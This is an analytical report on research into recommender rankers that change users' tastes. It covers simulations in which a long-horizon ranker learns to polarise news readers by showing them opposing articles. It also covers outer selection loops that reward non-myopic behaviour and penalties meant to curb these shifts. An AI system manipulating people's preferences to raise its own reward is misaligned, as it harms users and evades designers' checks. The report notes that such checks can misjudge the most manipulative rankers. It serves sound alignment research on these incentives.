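Facebook asks randomly chosen viewers of Reels, its short videos, "How well does this video match your interests?", and they answer on a five-point scale (PPC Land, *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model*, 2026). Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that a model trained on the answers increased engagement, retention and satisfaction. According to Meta figures cited by Social Media Today, the alignment between recommendations and users'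 true interests rose from 48.3% to more than 70%.

Platforms can also end up using surveys to increase retention. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduced a survey measure of individual posts and videos that predicted whether people would return the next day better than engagement signals or other survey measures. A ranker that used it improved engagement, retention and content quality in a 14-day test. Users give their own opinions, but the researchers justify the measure by how well it predicts continued use. Asking people whether they regretted the time they had spent might be worthwhile even if their answers predicted return visits badly.

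Facebook's question is one of these signals that come closest to measuring whether a recommendation was good for the viewer, but it measures how well the recommendation fits her current interests. If a year of Reels had given her a taste for street-fight videos, she could truthfully answer that the next one matched her interests very well.

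## How rankers push users toward tastes that are easier to satisfy

A feed could give a viewer that taste for street-fight videos in two ways. A myopic ranker might show her a few because she was mildly curious, and watching them might strengthen her interest, so that more of them ranked highly the next day. The change in her taste would be a side effect. A long-horizon ranker might show her the same videos because people who acquire the taste go on to watch more, so changing her taste would be a way to increase its reward. The two cases need different remedies, because shortening the ranker's horizon weakens the incentive to change her taste but doesn't prevent the side effect.

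### Growing fonder of whatever is on

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, study the side effect. Like Carroll and colleagues, they represent a user's preferences p and an item's features q as lists of numbers and calculate from these the item's value to the user, which they call her affinity for it. Each list has length 1, meaning that the squares of its entries add up to 1, so only the balance between a user's tastes matters. After the user consumes an item, her preferences become

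new p = p + η · (affinity) · q, rescaled to length 1

where η (eta) sets how fast she changes. If she likes the item, her preferences move towards it, and if she dislikes it they move away. Like RecSim's rule, this one deepens both likes and dislikes.

Take a viewer whose preferences are 0.6 for cooking and 0.8 for travel, with η at 0.1 and a catalogue of pure cooking and pure travel clips. A myopic ranker shows travel. One clip raises that entry to 0.88 and leaves cooking at 0.6, and rescaling gives 0.83 and 0.56. The ratio between the two tastes changes by 10% with every clip. (The rate formula in the paper's proposition is half as fast, but its proof gives this one.)

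| Clips watched | If all are travel: cooking / travel | If all are cooking: cooking / travel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 / 0.80 | 0.60 / 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.56 / 0.83 | 0.64 / 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.28 / 0.96 | 0.89 / 0.46 |
| 20 | 0.11 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 0.19 |

After twenty travel clips, the viewer has almost lost her interest in cooking, even though she hasn't seen any cooking clips. The rescaling causes this, because one taste can grow only if another shrinks. Real people can take up travel videos and still love cooking, so the rescaling probably overstates how much tastes narrow.

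The cooking column is more troubling. A viewer shown only cooking, her second favourite, would soon be delighted with it. If a perfect match scores 1 per clip, always showing travel falls short of a perfect score by about 1.3 points in total, and always showing cooking by about 3.2, however long she keeps watching. Over a thousand clips, the wrong choice lowers the ranker's score by less than two points.

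Dean and Morgenstern prove the general version. Showing a user any one item she likes even slightly will pull her preferences all the way to it, and the total shortfall never exceeds a fixed amount. The recommender therefore only needs to find out whether she likes or dislikes the item. Their simple procedure for this uses two items that point in roughly opposite directions, one of which she likes. The recommender picks one at random, shows it for a while and adds up her noisy responses. It keeps that item if the total is positive and otherwise switches to the other. Even then, the expected shortfall grows only with the logarithm of time.

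In this model, a recommender can get nearly perfect ratings even if it learned almost nothing about a user's original preferences. High ratings from long-standing users are therefore weak evidence that a platform found out what they wanted.

The effect on a whole population depends on the catalogue. If each user always gets the closest available item, the tastes of similar users converge on the same item. Dean and Morgenstern call this "mode collapse". Unlike polarisation, which splits a population into two opposed camps, mode collapse can produce as many clusters as there are items.

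They also look for a way to recommend things people like without changing what they like. Always showing the item closest to a user's tastes fails unless it matches them exactly. A random mixture can work if its items lie on different sides of the user's tastes, so that their effects cancel out. For the viewer above, half the clips could lean slightly more towards cooking than she does and half slightly more towards travel. Showing clips purely about one topic or the other, in proportion to her tastes, would not work, because she would get four travel clips for every three on cooking, and travel would slowly crowd cooking out. The method needs a varied catalogue and knowledge of the user's original preferences, and the proof assumes that people's preferences become harder to change over time.

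### Which interests run to extremes

Dean and Morgenstern's result comes from one update rule. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) examines which rules drive interests to extremes. It treats a user's interest in an item as a number with no upper or lower limit and assumes that the recommender keeps showing the item forever.

An interest is weakly degenerate if, for any limit, it is certain at some point to move further than that from its starting value. Apart from a technical continuity condition, this requires only a level above which the interest always has some chance of rising and below which it always has some chance of falling. An interest is strongly degenerate if it goes to plus or minus infinity and does not come back. This happens if the earlier conditions hold, the size of each step is also limited, and, far enough out in either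 direction, the average step moves the interest further out by at least some fixed amount.

The weak result is less alarming than it sounds, because an interest that moved up or down by the toss of a coin, with no feedback from the recommender, would meet its conditions. Strong degeneracy describes a feedback loop better because it depends on strong interests getting stronger.

The recommender determines how fast a user's interests change. In a simulation by Jiang and colleagues, clicking on an item slightly raises the user's interest in it, and not clicking lowers it by the same amount. A user with an interest of 1 clicks 73% of the time, so her interest rises more often than it falls. Jiang and colleagues compared five recommenders, each showing five of 100 items at a time for 5,000 steps. Random recommendations changed interests most slowly. Two standard methods that mix favourites with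 exploration changed them faster, and a myopic ranker with perfect knowledge of the user's current interests was faster still.

The ranker that changed users' interests fastest ignored what they currently liked and picked the items whose appeal grew most per click. According to Jiang and colleagues, this ranker changes users the most in their model and also gets the most clicks in the long run.

The paper says that every interest in the simulation runs to an extreme, but its settings don't support this. The simulation draws step sizes uniformly from −0.01 to 0.01. When the step is negative, a click makes the user less interested, as when someone tires of a song, and the interest drifts back towards the middle. Interests run to an extreme only for the half of the items that people like more the more they click on them.

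Adding a little noise to the perfectly informed ranker sped up the drift, because the ranker found items with faster-growing appeal by chance, while adding a lot of noise slowed it. The best protection was a catalogue that kept growing, together with continued exploration, so that no item had to be shown repeatedly. Video platforms gain new clips every minute, but this may not protect users, because an "item" in the paper can stand for a whole category, and a feed can keep showing a viewer different clips of street fights.

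*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyses a recommender that treats tastes as fixed, even though its recommendations draw users towards whatever it shows. Under some conditions it still learns what users like. The balance between showing known favourites and trying other things (exploration) matters a great deal, and recommenders that rely more on known favourites can polarise their users. The paper also describes a similar result by Rossi and colleagues (2021), in which less randomness made a news recommender more effective and its readers' opinions more extreme. Designers usually add exploration to improve the recommender's data, but in these models it also affects what people come to like.

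### When behaviour narrows and tastes do not

A feedback loop can make people behave more alike even if nobody's tastes change. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated communities of 100 users whose preferences stayed fixed throughout each run. Users chose items based partly on what they knew of their own tastes and partly on how high the recommender ranked each item.

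In one version, the researchers trained each recommender once, after 50 rounds, and observed the results for another 50. In the other, they retrained it every round from the tenth on, using data that its earlier recommendations had influenced. They then paired each user with the most similar other user and measured how much the items they consumed overlapped. For comparison, they gave the same users ideal recommendations based on their true preferences.

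When the recommenders were trained only once, the overlap rose slightly and then returned to the ideal level. With repeated retraining, it kept growing beyond the ideal for every method except random recommendation, and users got no more value. The users who did worst relative to the ideal tended to be those whose behaviour had become most like their neighbours'. Some of them probably had unusual tastes that the recommenders represented badly.

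In these communities, users' histories could grow more alike even though the platform had not changed their tastes.

### Users who ignore the feed

The users in these models respond to recommendations without noticing that they are changing. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) gives one simulated user a way to resist. Each user has an innate opinion between −1 and 1, to which she tends to return. If she clicks on a recommendation, her next opinion is a weighted average of her innate opinion, her friends' opinions and the recommendation. If she doesn't click, the average leaves out the recommendation.

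In an example where the user has no outside friends, her own last opinion takes their place in the model. Her innate opinion is 0, and the platform always recommends content at 1. The weights are 0.4 on her innate opinion, 0.4 on her last opinion and 0.2 on the recommended content. Her first click moves her opinion to 0.20 and her second to 0.28. If she always clicked, it would settle at 0.33. If she instead halves her chance of clicking whenever her opinion is 0.25 or more from where it began, two clicks in a row are enough to lower that chance. Each time she skips a recommendation, her opinion moves halfway back to 0.

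Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that the user's chance of clicking falls to zero if constant clicking would have pushed her opinion past her limit. She then returns to her innate opinion if no one else influences her, but the recommender can still affect her opinion through friends who keep clicking. By not clicking, she also gives up the value of the content, so the strategy suits only people who care enough about keeping their opinions.

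The result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that once the user lowers her chance of clicking, she never raises it, even after her opinion has recovered, so her only defence is in effect to leave. The second is that she accurately remembers what she used to think, though someone whose tastes shifted over two years might believe she had always had her current ones. The users in Dean and Morgenstern's model couldn't use this defence, because their preferences have no tendency to return to what they were.

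### Why concentrated tastes earn more

In the cases described so far, the ranker gains when its users change but doesn't choose items in order to change them. It has an incentive to do so if some kinds of users bring more reward and it can turn other users into those kinds.

One viewer might have a 30% chance of clicking on a video from any of three topics, while another has an 80% chance for one topic and 5% for each of the other two. Random recommendations would get a click 30% of the time from either viewer. A ranker that accurately predicts these chances would get a click 30% of the time from the first viewer and 80% from the second, because its click rate depends on each viewer's strongest preference rather than their average one.

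A ranker also gets more clicks when a user's tastes are easier to predict. Suppose a viewer wants either cooking or football on a given evening, with equal probability, and clicks 80% of the time on a video that suits her mood and never on the other kind. The ranker can't observe her mood, so it gets a click 40% of the time. If she lost interest in football and wanted cooking every evening, it would get a click 80% of the time, even though she would enjoy cooking no more than before.

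Users who are easier to predict also don't always engage more. A viewer who never clicks is perfectly predictable but generates no reward for a ranker scored on clicks. If people tire quickly of a favourite, as in Knight's model, a viewer with several interests may generate more reward than a viewer with only one. Whether narrowing a user's tastes benefits a ranker therefore depends on how its reward is defined and how the user responds to repetition.

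### A myopic learner with an outer loop

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduces the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in the data an algorithm receives that is caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. A news recommender can cause such a shift by changing what its readers want, or by driving some of them away and so changing the mix of readers. The shift can be desirable, as when a collision-warning system changes its own data by preventing crashes. It is a problem when designers want a recommender to get better at predicting its readers, but it scores higher by making them easier to predict.

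Myopic training looks like an obvious safeguard, since changing the user pays off only later. Krueger and colleagues devised small "unit tests" to check whether it works. One is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

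Cooperating always lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next step's reward by one point, which is the same structure as showing Kale. The test checks whether a learner that is supposed to be myopic really is. A learner with a discount factor of 0 should ignore the later point and defect, and it passes if it does, even though constant defection earns −0.5 per step and constant cooperation earns 0.

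Ordinary myopic learners passed, but they often failed when the researchers added an outer loop called population-based training, which many engineers use to tune learning systems. It trains many learners side by side, each in its own copy of the environment, and at regular intervals replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Although each learner is still trained only on its immediate reward, the outer loop selects for learners that invest in the future. When it compares scores, a learner that happens to cooperate steadily has a reward of 0 and a steady defector has −0.5, so it copies the cooperator. Failures were more common with larger populations and shorter intervals between comparisons.

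In the other unit test, a learner must predict two random numbers whose best forecast is zero. If it forecasts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. Simple learners passed this test too, but with the outer loop added, many again accepted a worse forecast now for an easier problem later.

One learner, Q-learning with a discount factor of 0, failed without an outer loop, settling into mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs. Defecting pays well just after cooperation, but a learner that keeps defecting then gets repeated rewards of −0.5, which lowers its estimate of defection's value. This happened only under starting conditions chosen to produce it, and Q-learning always learned to defect without them, so the result is a much weaker warning than the one for the outer loop.

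A proposed remedy, context swapping, moves every learner to a different copy of the environment after each step. The benefit of cooperating then goes to whichever learner arrives next, so cooperators no longer outscore the rest. This returned the results of both unit tests to nearly normal, though learners in the smallest populations with the shortest intervals still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

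Krueger and colleagues tested context swapping in a more realistic setting, a simulated news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing an article raised the reader's interest in that type, and readers came back more often if the top article interested them. They trained the recommender only to predict clicks. With population-based training, it became accurate sooner, and readers' interests changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, a single type of reader usually made up almost the whole audience. Context swapping didn't noticeably reduce these shifts. The researchers think swapping works poorly here because the copies of the site become different, so the right recommendation in one may be wrong in another.

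The experiment was designed so that readers would change under any recommender. The outer loop made these changes larger, but only for recommenders with more than about 60% accuracy. Below this level, recommenders with the outer loop changed readers less than those without it.

A company's release process could have the same effect as population-based training. Engineers test several versions of a myopic ranker on separate groups of users and keep the one with the best retention. If one version happens to make its users more habitual, its retention improves and the company is more likely to keep it, though nobody designed it to do so. Each group stays with its own version during the test, so nothing like context swapping interferes with this selection. A two-week test would miss most slow changes in taste. But a company that ran longer tests to protect its users could strengthen the selection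 if it judged the results by engagement.

### A news feed that learns to polarise

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) examines rankers that explicitly optimize for future rewards. It builds on a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that such a system could learn to alter people's interests and beliefs. It uses the term "user tampering" for cases where a recommender can raise its long-term reward by influencing the user's hidden preferences or opinions. Tampering changes how readily the user clicks, while the reward function stays the same and still counts clicks.

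Tampering is possible, or "learnable", if the recommender can affect the user's opinions and gains from doing so. The recommender actually tampers, or "exploits" this possibility, if its trained policy differs in at least one situation from the policy that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences.

This definition is clear, but it doesn't depend on whether the ranker harms the user. A ranker that showed Kale to build up a user's satisfaction would also act differently in a world where satisfaction never changed. If satisfaction counts as one of the user's hidden preferences, leading her to better content is also tampering under this definition.

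In the simulation, a recommender offers a user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and 10% for each of the other two sources. The other users include moderates, right-wingers and a centrist, who clicks on 40% of centrist articles and 20% of the rest. Whenever a left-wing user gets a right-wing article, her chance of clicking on left-wing ones tends to rise, up to a limit of 75%. The same happens in reverse to right-wing users. This rule simplifies a finding that exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation.

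The recommender can't observe these probabilities and has only a count of what it has shown and what the user has clicked on. The researchers trained it by Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.999 and a reward of 1 for each click.

With left-wing users, the recommender learned a three-phase strategy. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed mostly left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter, it showed mainly right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked on. It spent the second half on left-wing articles, which they now clicked on much more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and used the same strategy on new users whose starting probabilities did not appear in training. Nothing in the simulation could change centrist users' opinions, and the recommender showed them what they liked.

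A rough calculation shows why the middle phase increases total clicks. If each right-wing article raises the strong left user's chance of clicking on a left-wing article by a fifth, four of them take that chance from 40% to the limit of 75%. Those four articles bring about 0.4 clicks in total, and the 26 left-wing articles that follow bring 19.5. Showing 30 left-wing articles, with no polarisation, would bring 12. A myopic ranker that already had an accurate estimate of her tastes would never show the right-wing articles, because she is only a quarter as likely to click on them.

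Kasirzadeh and Evans also found that a simple recommender earned similar rewards to the trained one. It chose sources at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever had done best. They conclude that training led to the unsafe strategy even though a safer one was about as good, and repeated training runs gave the same result. But the simple recommender also polarises people by accident, because its ten random articles include about three from the opposing side. With the one-fifth figure, it would earn about 16 clicks from the strong left user, and most of its advantage over 12 would come from that polarisation. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a recommender could do equally well without polarising its users.

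Carroll and colleagues have simulated reward-driven shifts of this kind as well, and tried to penalise them.

### Would a real platform have the same incentive?

Krueger and colleagues distinguish between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive is present if some behaviour would raise the reward. It is revealed if the training method could lead the system to that behaviour, given enough capacity and experience. It is pursued if the system behaves that way. In a real recommender, an incentive to change users' tastes might be present but not revealed, or present but not pursued.

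The incentive to shift users' tastes appears only when the ranker is optimized over a long enough horizon, or when an outer loop supplies one. With the one-fifth figure, showing an opposing article loses 0.3 of a click now but adds 0.08 of a click to every left-wing article afterwards, so the ranker recovers the loss after four articles. If the effect were a thousandth of that size, recovery would take 3,750 articles. For someone who saw a hundred a day, that would be more than five weeks, and the loss would be recovered only if the effect didn't fade in the meantime. YouTube's REINFORCE recommender counted rewards for 4 to 10 hours, so it had no incentive to accept a loss that would take weeks to recover. A ranker trained on retention over months might have that incentive.

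The ranker also needs enough data to find the strategy. The simulated recommender could train on an unlimited supply of users, each reset after 30 articles. A real platform observes each person's life only once, and the data are very noisy. The small-advantage problem also makes the benefits of polarising someone as hard to learn as the benefits of Kale. Kasirzadeh and Evans used a simple form of Q-learning because it is certain to find the best strategy eventually. They acknowledge that the neural-network versions used in industry might settle on a safe strategy even where an unsafe one would earn more reward.

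Large platforms have the advantage of pooling evidence from hundreds of millions of people and choosing from enormous catalogues. Even if the average video hardly changes anyone's tastes, a few may change them a lot, and a ranker that scores every video by long-term value will favour those few if the change leads people to watch more.

Sceptics mainly object that, in each of these simulations, the researchers decided that recommendations would change people and how. The ranker learned to exploit an effect they had built in. That can't show that real people have the same susceptibility, or that it is strong enough for a ranker to benefit from exploiting it. Political opinions also depend on family, work and events, and a feed may have little influence by comparison. Kasirzadeh and Evans concede much of this. They call their environment highly abstract and say we can learn more from it about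 whether tampering can happen than about what it would look like in practice.

The objection is right that these papers can't measure the size of the danger, but it is less convincing as a reason to dismiss the mechanism. The simulated recommender had no built-in concept of polarisation. It learned from clicks alone which users it could shift and in which direction, and it didn't push the centrist either way. If some way of shifting real users increases engagement, a capable enough ranker that optimises over a long horizon should tend to find it, even if its designers haven't thought of it.

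It would be hard to detect a ranker pushing users toward tastes that are easier to satisfy. A ranker that keeps showing people things they rarely click on might be polarising them, but it might also be exploring their tastes or introducing them to something they will come to value. To apply Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, engineers would have to train a second copy of the ranker in a world where recommendations don't change people, then check whether it recommended different things. They can build such a world only in simulation, and they need a good model of how their real users change for the comparison to be informative.

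## Predicting and penalising a preference shift before deployment

To find out whether a ranker is changing people's tastes, engineers need to estimate how the same people would have changed without it. Carroll and colleagues propose getting this estimate from data that platforms already hold. They train a model of users on past slates and choices, simulate those users under a new ranker before deployment, and compare the predicted changes with a baseline. Designers can also include the comparison in the ranker's reward so that training discourages the changes.

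### Inferring tastes from past choices

The logs contain slates and choices but no preferences, so a neural network infers the preferences. The network takes a user's history and produces a probability distribution over what she likes now. A choice model, which the researchers supply, combines this distribution with the next slate to give the probability that she picks each item. Training adjusts the network to make the items users picked as probable as possible.

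The choice model lets the method distinguish a changed feed from a changed taste. Suppose a viewer watches ten clips a day. In January, a tenth of her feed is football, and she watches one football clip a day. By June, three-tenths of it is football, and she watches three. A logit model predicts this increase from the larger supply alone, so the network's estimate of her interest need not rise. If she watched six, the network would infer that she had come to like football. The method still couldn't distinguish a taste from a belief, as in the solar-panel example, because "preferences" here means whatever drives her choices at the moment.

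To forecast the effect of a new ranker, a program runs the network in a loop. The ranker picks a slate, the network estimates the user's preferences, and the choice model draws a choice. The program adds both to the user's history and repeats these steps. Averaging many runs gives a forecast of the user's preferences at each later step.

The old recommender may already have changed existing users' preferences. Carroll and colleagues therefore train one network to infer a user's initial preferences from her later choices, and another to predict how those preferences would develop under a different recommender. Together, the networks estimate what her preferences would be today if she had used that recommender from the start.

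### Scoring items by what the user would have liked

Ordinary engagement metrics don't penalise changes in users' preferences. To add a penalty, Carroll and colleagues list a few changes they trust, which they call "safe shifts", and measure how far a ranker departs from them. They don't try to define a bad change.

The crudest safe shift is no change at all, which means scoring items by the user's initial preferences. The other safe shift is the "natural preference shift", the change that would occur if the user received random recommendations. Carroll and colleagues would like to know how a user's tastes would develop if she could see the whole catalogue and choose freely. They use a random feed as a practical substitute because it at least removes the ranker's influence over what she sees.

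To calculate the distance, D, take each item the user picks, subtract its value under the safe preferences from its value under the user's present preferences, and add up the differences. The viewer from earlier in the report had preferences of 0.8 for cooking and 0.1 for football. Suppose a new ranker raises his football preference to 0.9, while a random feed would have raised it to 0.3, his natural preference. Each football clip he watches then adds 0.8 to his distance from his initial preferences and 0.6 to his distance from his natural ones. A cooking clip adds nothing to either distance because his preference for cooking is 0.8 in every case.

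D can be negative, so it is not a true distance. If the same viewer's preference for cooking fell from 0.8 to 0.5 while the feed kept showing it, each cooking clip would contribute −0.3. D therefore detects changes that make people like their feed more, while the engagement score has to discourage changes that make them like it less.

### Adding the scores to the reward

For training, Carroll and colleagues subtract both distances from engagement, with weights ν₁ and ν₂. Collecting the terms gives

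reward = (1 − ν₁ − ν₂) · r_now + ν₁ · r_initial + ν₂ · r_natural

where each r is the value of the chosen item by one set of preferences. With both weights at a third, the three scores count equally, as they do in the experiments. (The printed training procedure adds the distance instead of subtracting it, which would reward preference shifts. This appears to be a slip, since the formula elsewhere in the paper has a minus sign.)

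The football clip now scores 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 1.3, and a cooking clip scores 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.4. A ranker that counted only present preferences would show football, but with the other two scores included it shows cooking. A long-horizon ranker also has much less to gain from creating the taste for football.

### A simulation in which manipulation pays

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. In the simulation, each user's tastes and each item are represented as directions on a circle. An item's value to a user is 1 if it points the same way as her tastes, 0 if it is at a right angle to them and −1 if it points the opposite way, so the total value of ten choices is at most 10.

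The users start with tastes around 130°. Their choices are more consistent, and so more predictable, when their tastes are around 80° or 270°. The effect is much stronger at 270°. With the published settings, a random feed would score about 0.45 per choice with a user at 80° and 0.86 with one at 270°. A ranker scored on engagement therefore scores higher by moving users to 270°, even though an item there has a value of about −0.77 for someone whose tastes are still at 130°.

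The rule for how the simulated users change adapts an economic theory in which people drift towards preferences that suit what they expect to be offered. The users also exaggerate any imbalance in what they see, so after a slate with 60% of one kind of content and 40% of another, they expect about 77% and 23% in future. They must pick something from every slate and can't leave, so the ranker never loses users by showing them items they don't want.

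The data consisted of 10,000 trajectories of ten choices each, three-quarters of them for training. In the first round of tests, however, the rankers trained directly on the simulated users, and the researchers calculated the scores from the users' true rules of change. The long-horizon rankers had a discount factor of 0.99.

| Chosen items scored by | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic, penalised | Long-horizon, penalised |
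|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised long-horizon ranker got the most engagement, but the items users engaged with had no net value when judged by their initial preferences. It shifted users' preferences into one small region. The myopic ranker shifted them in the same direction, but less far. With a random feed, they would have drifted towards the other region, near 80°.

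With the penalty, the long-horizon ranker kept users' preferences much closer to both baselines. Its lead in the bottom row is weak evidence, because it was trained to maximise that sum. The researchers' plots of users' final preferences are better evidence, and they show that the concentration largely disappeared.

Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight. For a company already using the myopic ranker, the loss would be only 7%. The penalised myopic ranker did better than the unpenalised one on every measure, including engagement, but the researchers regard its behaviour as somewhat arbitrary because it optimises the penalised score only one step at a time.

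Users of the penalised long-horizon ranker also picked items that were worth more by their old preferences (6.21) than by their present ones (5.28), so their preferences had still shifted somewhat.

### When the user model is learned

A real platform would have only the learned model of its users. Carroll and colleagues repeated the scoring with that model, for the same long-horizon rankers:

| Chosen items scored by | Unpenalised, true | Unpenalised, estimated | Penalised, true | Penalised, estimated |
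|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present preferences | 7.49 | 5.58 | 5.28 | 5.42 |
| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 1.28 | 6.21 | 5.57 |
| Natural preferences | −1.09 | 2.05 | 4.57 | 3.88 |
| Sum | 6.33 | 8.91 | 16.05 | 14.87 |

The estimates put the two rankers in the right order, which is the result the researchers emphasise. They were accurate for the penalised ranker but far too favourable to the unpenalised one, whose estimated score by natural preferences was 2.05 when the true score was −1.09. A company using these estimates to choose between the two would choose correctly, but if it approved any ranker that scored above a fixed threshold, it could approve one it meant to block.

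The likely reason is that a manipulative ranker leads users into histories unlike any in the training data, so the model has to extrapolate. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a large difference between the old and new rankers can make the predictions less accurate. A safety check that relies on these predictions may therefore be least accurate for the rankers that change people most.

Training on the learned model worked better. The resulting penalised ranker scored 5.48 for engagement and 5.61 by initial preferences when tested on the true users, close to the scores of the ranker trained directly on those users. The unpenalised ranker trained on the learned model scored 6.40 and −1.24.

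### What the method requires of a real platform

The procedure depends on knowing how people choose. Without that knowledge, Carroll and colleagues think it is too difficult to infer both preferences and how they change. When they tested a choice model with the wrong levels of consistency, the network's estimates stayed close to the best possible ones. Larger errors worsened both the results and the model's predictions of people's choices, so a platform would have some warning. But different preferences can produce identical choices, so good predictions don't show that the inferred preferences are right.

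The training data were also unusually helpful because they contained many examples of the random feed the network later had to simulate, which are rare in commercial logs. In half of the trajectories, the old recommender showed an even mix of the whole catalogue four times out of five.

Kuaishou's KuaiRand dataset is an exception, because the app occasionally replaced a video in a normal feed with a randomly chosen one. *When Category Means Move* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of recommendation for the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos. On average, people watched about 13% of a video when it was inserted at random and 34% when the normal system recommended it.

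These were single videos in otherwise normal feeds. If every video were random, many people would presumably stop using the app. A heavy user's "natural" preferences would then be those she would have formed by using the app for months, when in fact she would have deleted it.

A random feed isn't neutral either, since it reflects the mix of items in the catalogue. In the SlateQ simulator, a random feed would mostly show low-quality videos, and using it as the baseline would mean counting any tastes it encouraged as natural. For a social network, a chronological feed from the accounts a person follows might be a more realistic baseline, though friends and publishers also influence people's preferences.

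Carroll and colleagues say that they designed the environment so that a long-horizon ranker would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that real settings may lack this property. The experiment shows that the method can detect a large shift where one exists, but not how often it would wrongly flag a long-horizon ranker whose extra engagement was harmless.

### Would the penalty block a good change?

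The penalty measures how far tastes have moved from a baseline, not whether the new tastes are better or worse. Suppose gossip clips are worth 0.6 to a viewer under all three sets of preferences. History documentaries were worth 0.1 to her at first and would be worth 0.2 after a random feed, but after a few good recommendations they are worth 0.9. With equal weights, a documentary scores 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.2 and a gossip clip scores 1.8. The ranker therefore goes back to recommending gossip, although she now prefers documentaries and may be very glad to have discovered them.

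If each of the two extra scores had a fifth of the weight of engagement, the documentary would win by 0.96 to 0.84. A street-fight video with the same three values would also win. Changing the weights changes how heavily the ranker penalises preference shifts, but it can't make the ranker favour shifts that are good for people over shifts that are bad for them.

Carroll and colleagues accept that their list of safe shifts is incomplete and that the method will penalise some harmless rankers. This matters much less if the score only prompts an investigation. A reviewer who sees that a new ranker is moving people from gossip to history can approve it, whereas a fixed term in the reward would still penalise it. Designers could also add to the list, for example by including changes that the viewer has asked for.

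Two years later, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) criticised both baselines in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In one of their examples, Bob already believes in conspiracy theories. A system that scores everything by his initial preferences would keep showing him conspiracies and, if he lost interest, would try to win him back. Using natural preferences avoids this lock-in, but the system then doesn't help people develop beyond what they would have done without it.

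*Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) penalises a specific harm rather than preference change in general. Its recommender never shows harmful content but can alter users' interests so that they are more likely to seek it out elsewhere. The algorithms maximise clicks while minimising that likelihood, and the researchers tested them in a simulation that started from real film ratings. Such a penalty would not apply to the documentaries, provided somebody had decided in advance which content was harmful.

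### Keeping the ranker myopic

A simpler option is to shorten the horizon, so that the ranker can't increase its reward by changing anyone's preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues show when this works, using another version of Bob's story in which he starts out disliking conspiracies. The first exposure scores −100 but turns him into a believer, and each later exposure scores 100. The total is zero after two steps and positive from the third, so a ranker with a horizon of one or two steps gains nothing by converting him.

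Clickbait, like Choc, is the opposite case. A myopic ranker shows it, while a long-horizon ranker learns that it reduces the user's trust. A company that kept its ranker myopic would give up deliberately guiding users towards better content. It would still cause some of the changes it wanted to avoid, either as side effects or through an outer loop that selects among rankers.

### Removing the path through preferences

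Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, keep the long horizon but remove the incentive to shift preferences. They call part of the environment "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A viewer's preferences are an example. A recommendation can raise later clicks by several causal paths, and the ranker's reward excludes the effect of those that run through the viewer's preferences. To calculate this reward, designers assume that those preferences develop as they would have under some default, such as a random feed.

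With this path removed, the ranker that polarised its news readers would not be rewarded for the extra clicks that followed. Showing an opposing article would then only lose clicks, so the ranker's objective would not favour it.

Carroll and colleagues' penalty reduces a ranker's reward whenever tastes move away from the baseline, whereas a path-specific objective neither rewards nor penalises the ranker for moving them. A ranker trained on the path-specific objective can still respond to changes with other causes. If a viewer takes up football because of her friends, the ranker can start showing her football, but it has no incentive to make her a fan.

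Designers still have to decide what counts as delicate. In the Choc-Kale model, all the later benefit of Kale comes through the user's satisfaction. If designers treat satisfaction as delicate, the ranker goes back to showing Choc every time. If they don't, the ranker can still build up satisfaction, or habit if that is what the variable really represents.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site. They treated readers' interests as delicate but not their loyalty, reasoning that a site may fairly win loyalty through good service. They tried three defaults: interests that stay fixed, interests that develop under random recommendations, and a simple rule that slightly increases each reader's interest in their favourite topic. All three slowed the drift in interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time.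 None stopped the drift, because the simulated readers grow fonder of whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed their interests somewhat.

The approach is therefore safe only if the delicate state is also "stable", meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face pressure from many directions. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, the preferences of the viewer who lost her interest in cooking after twenty travel clips are not stable in this sense.

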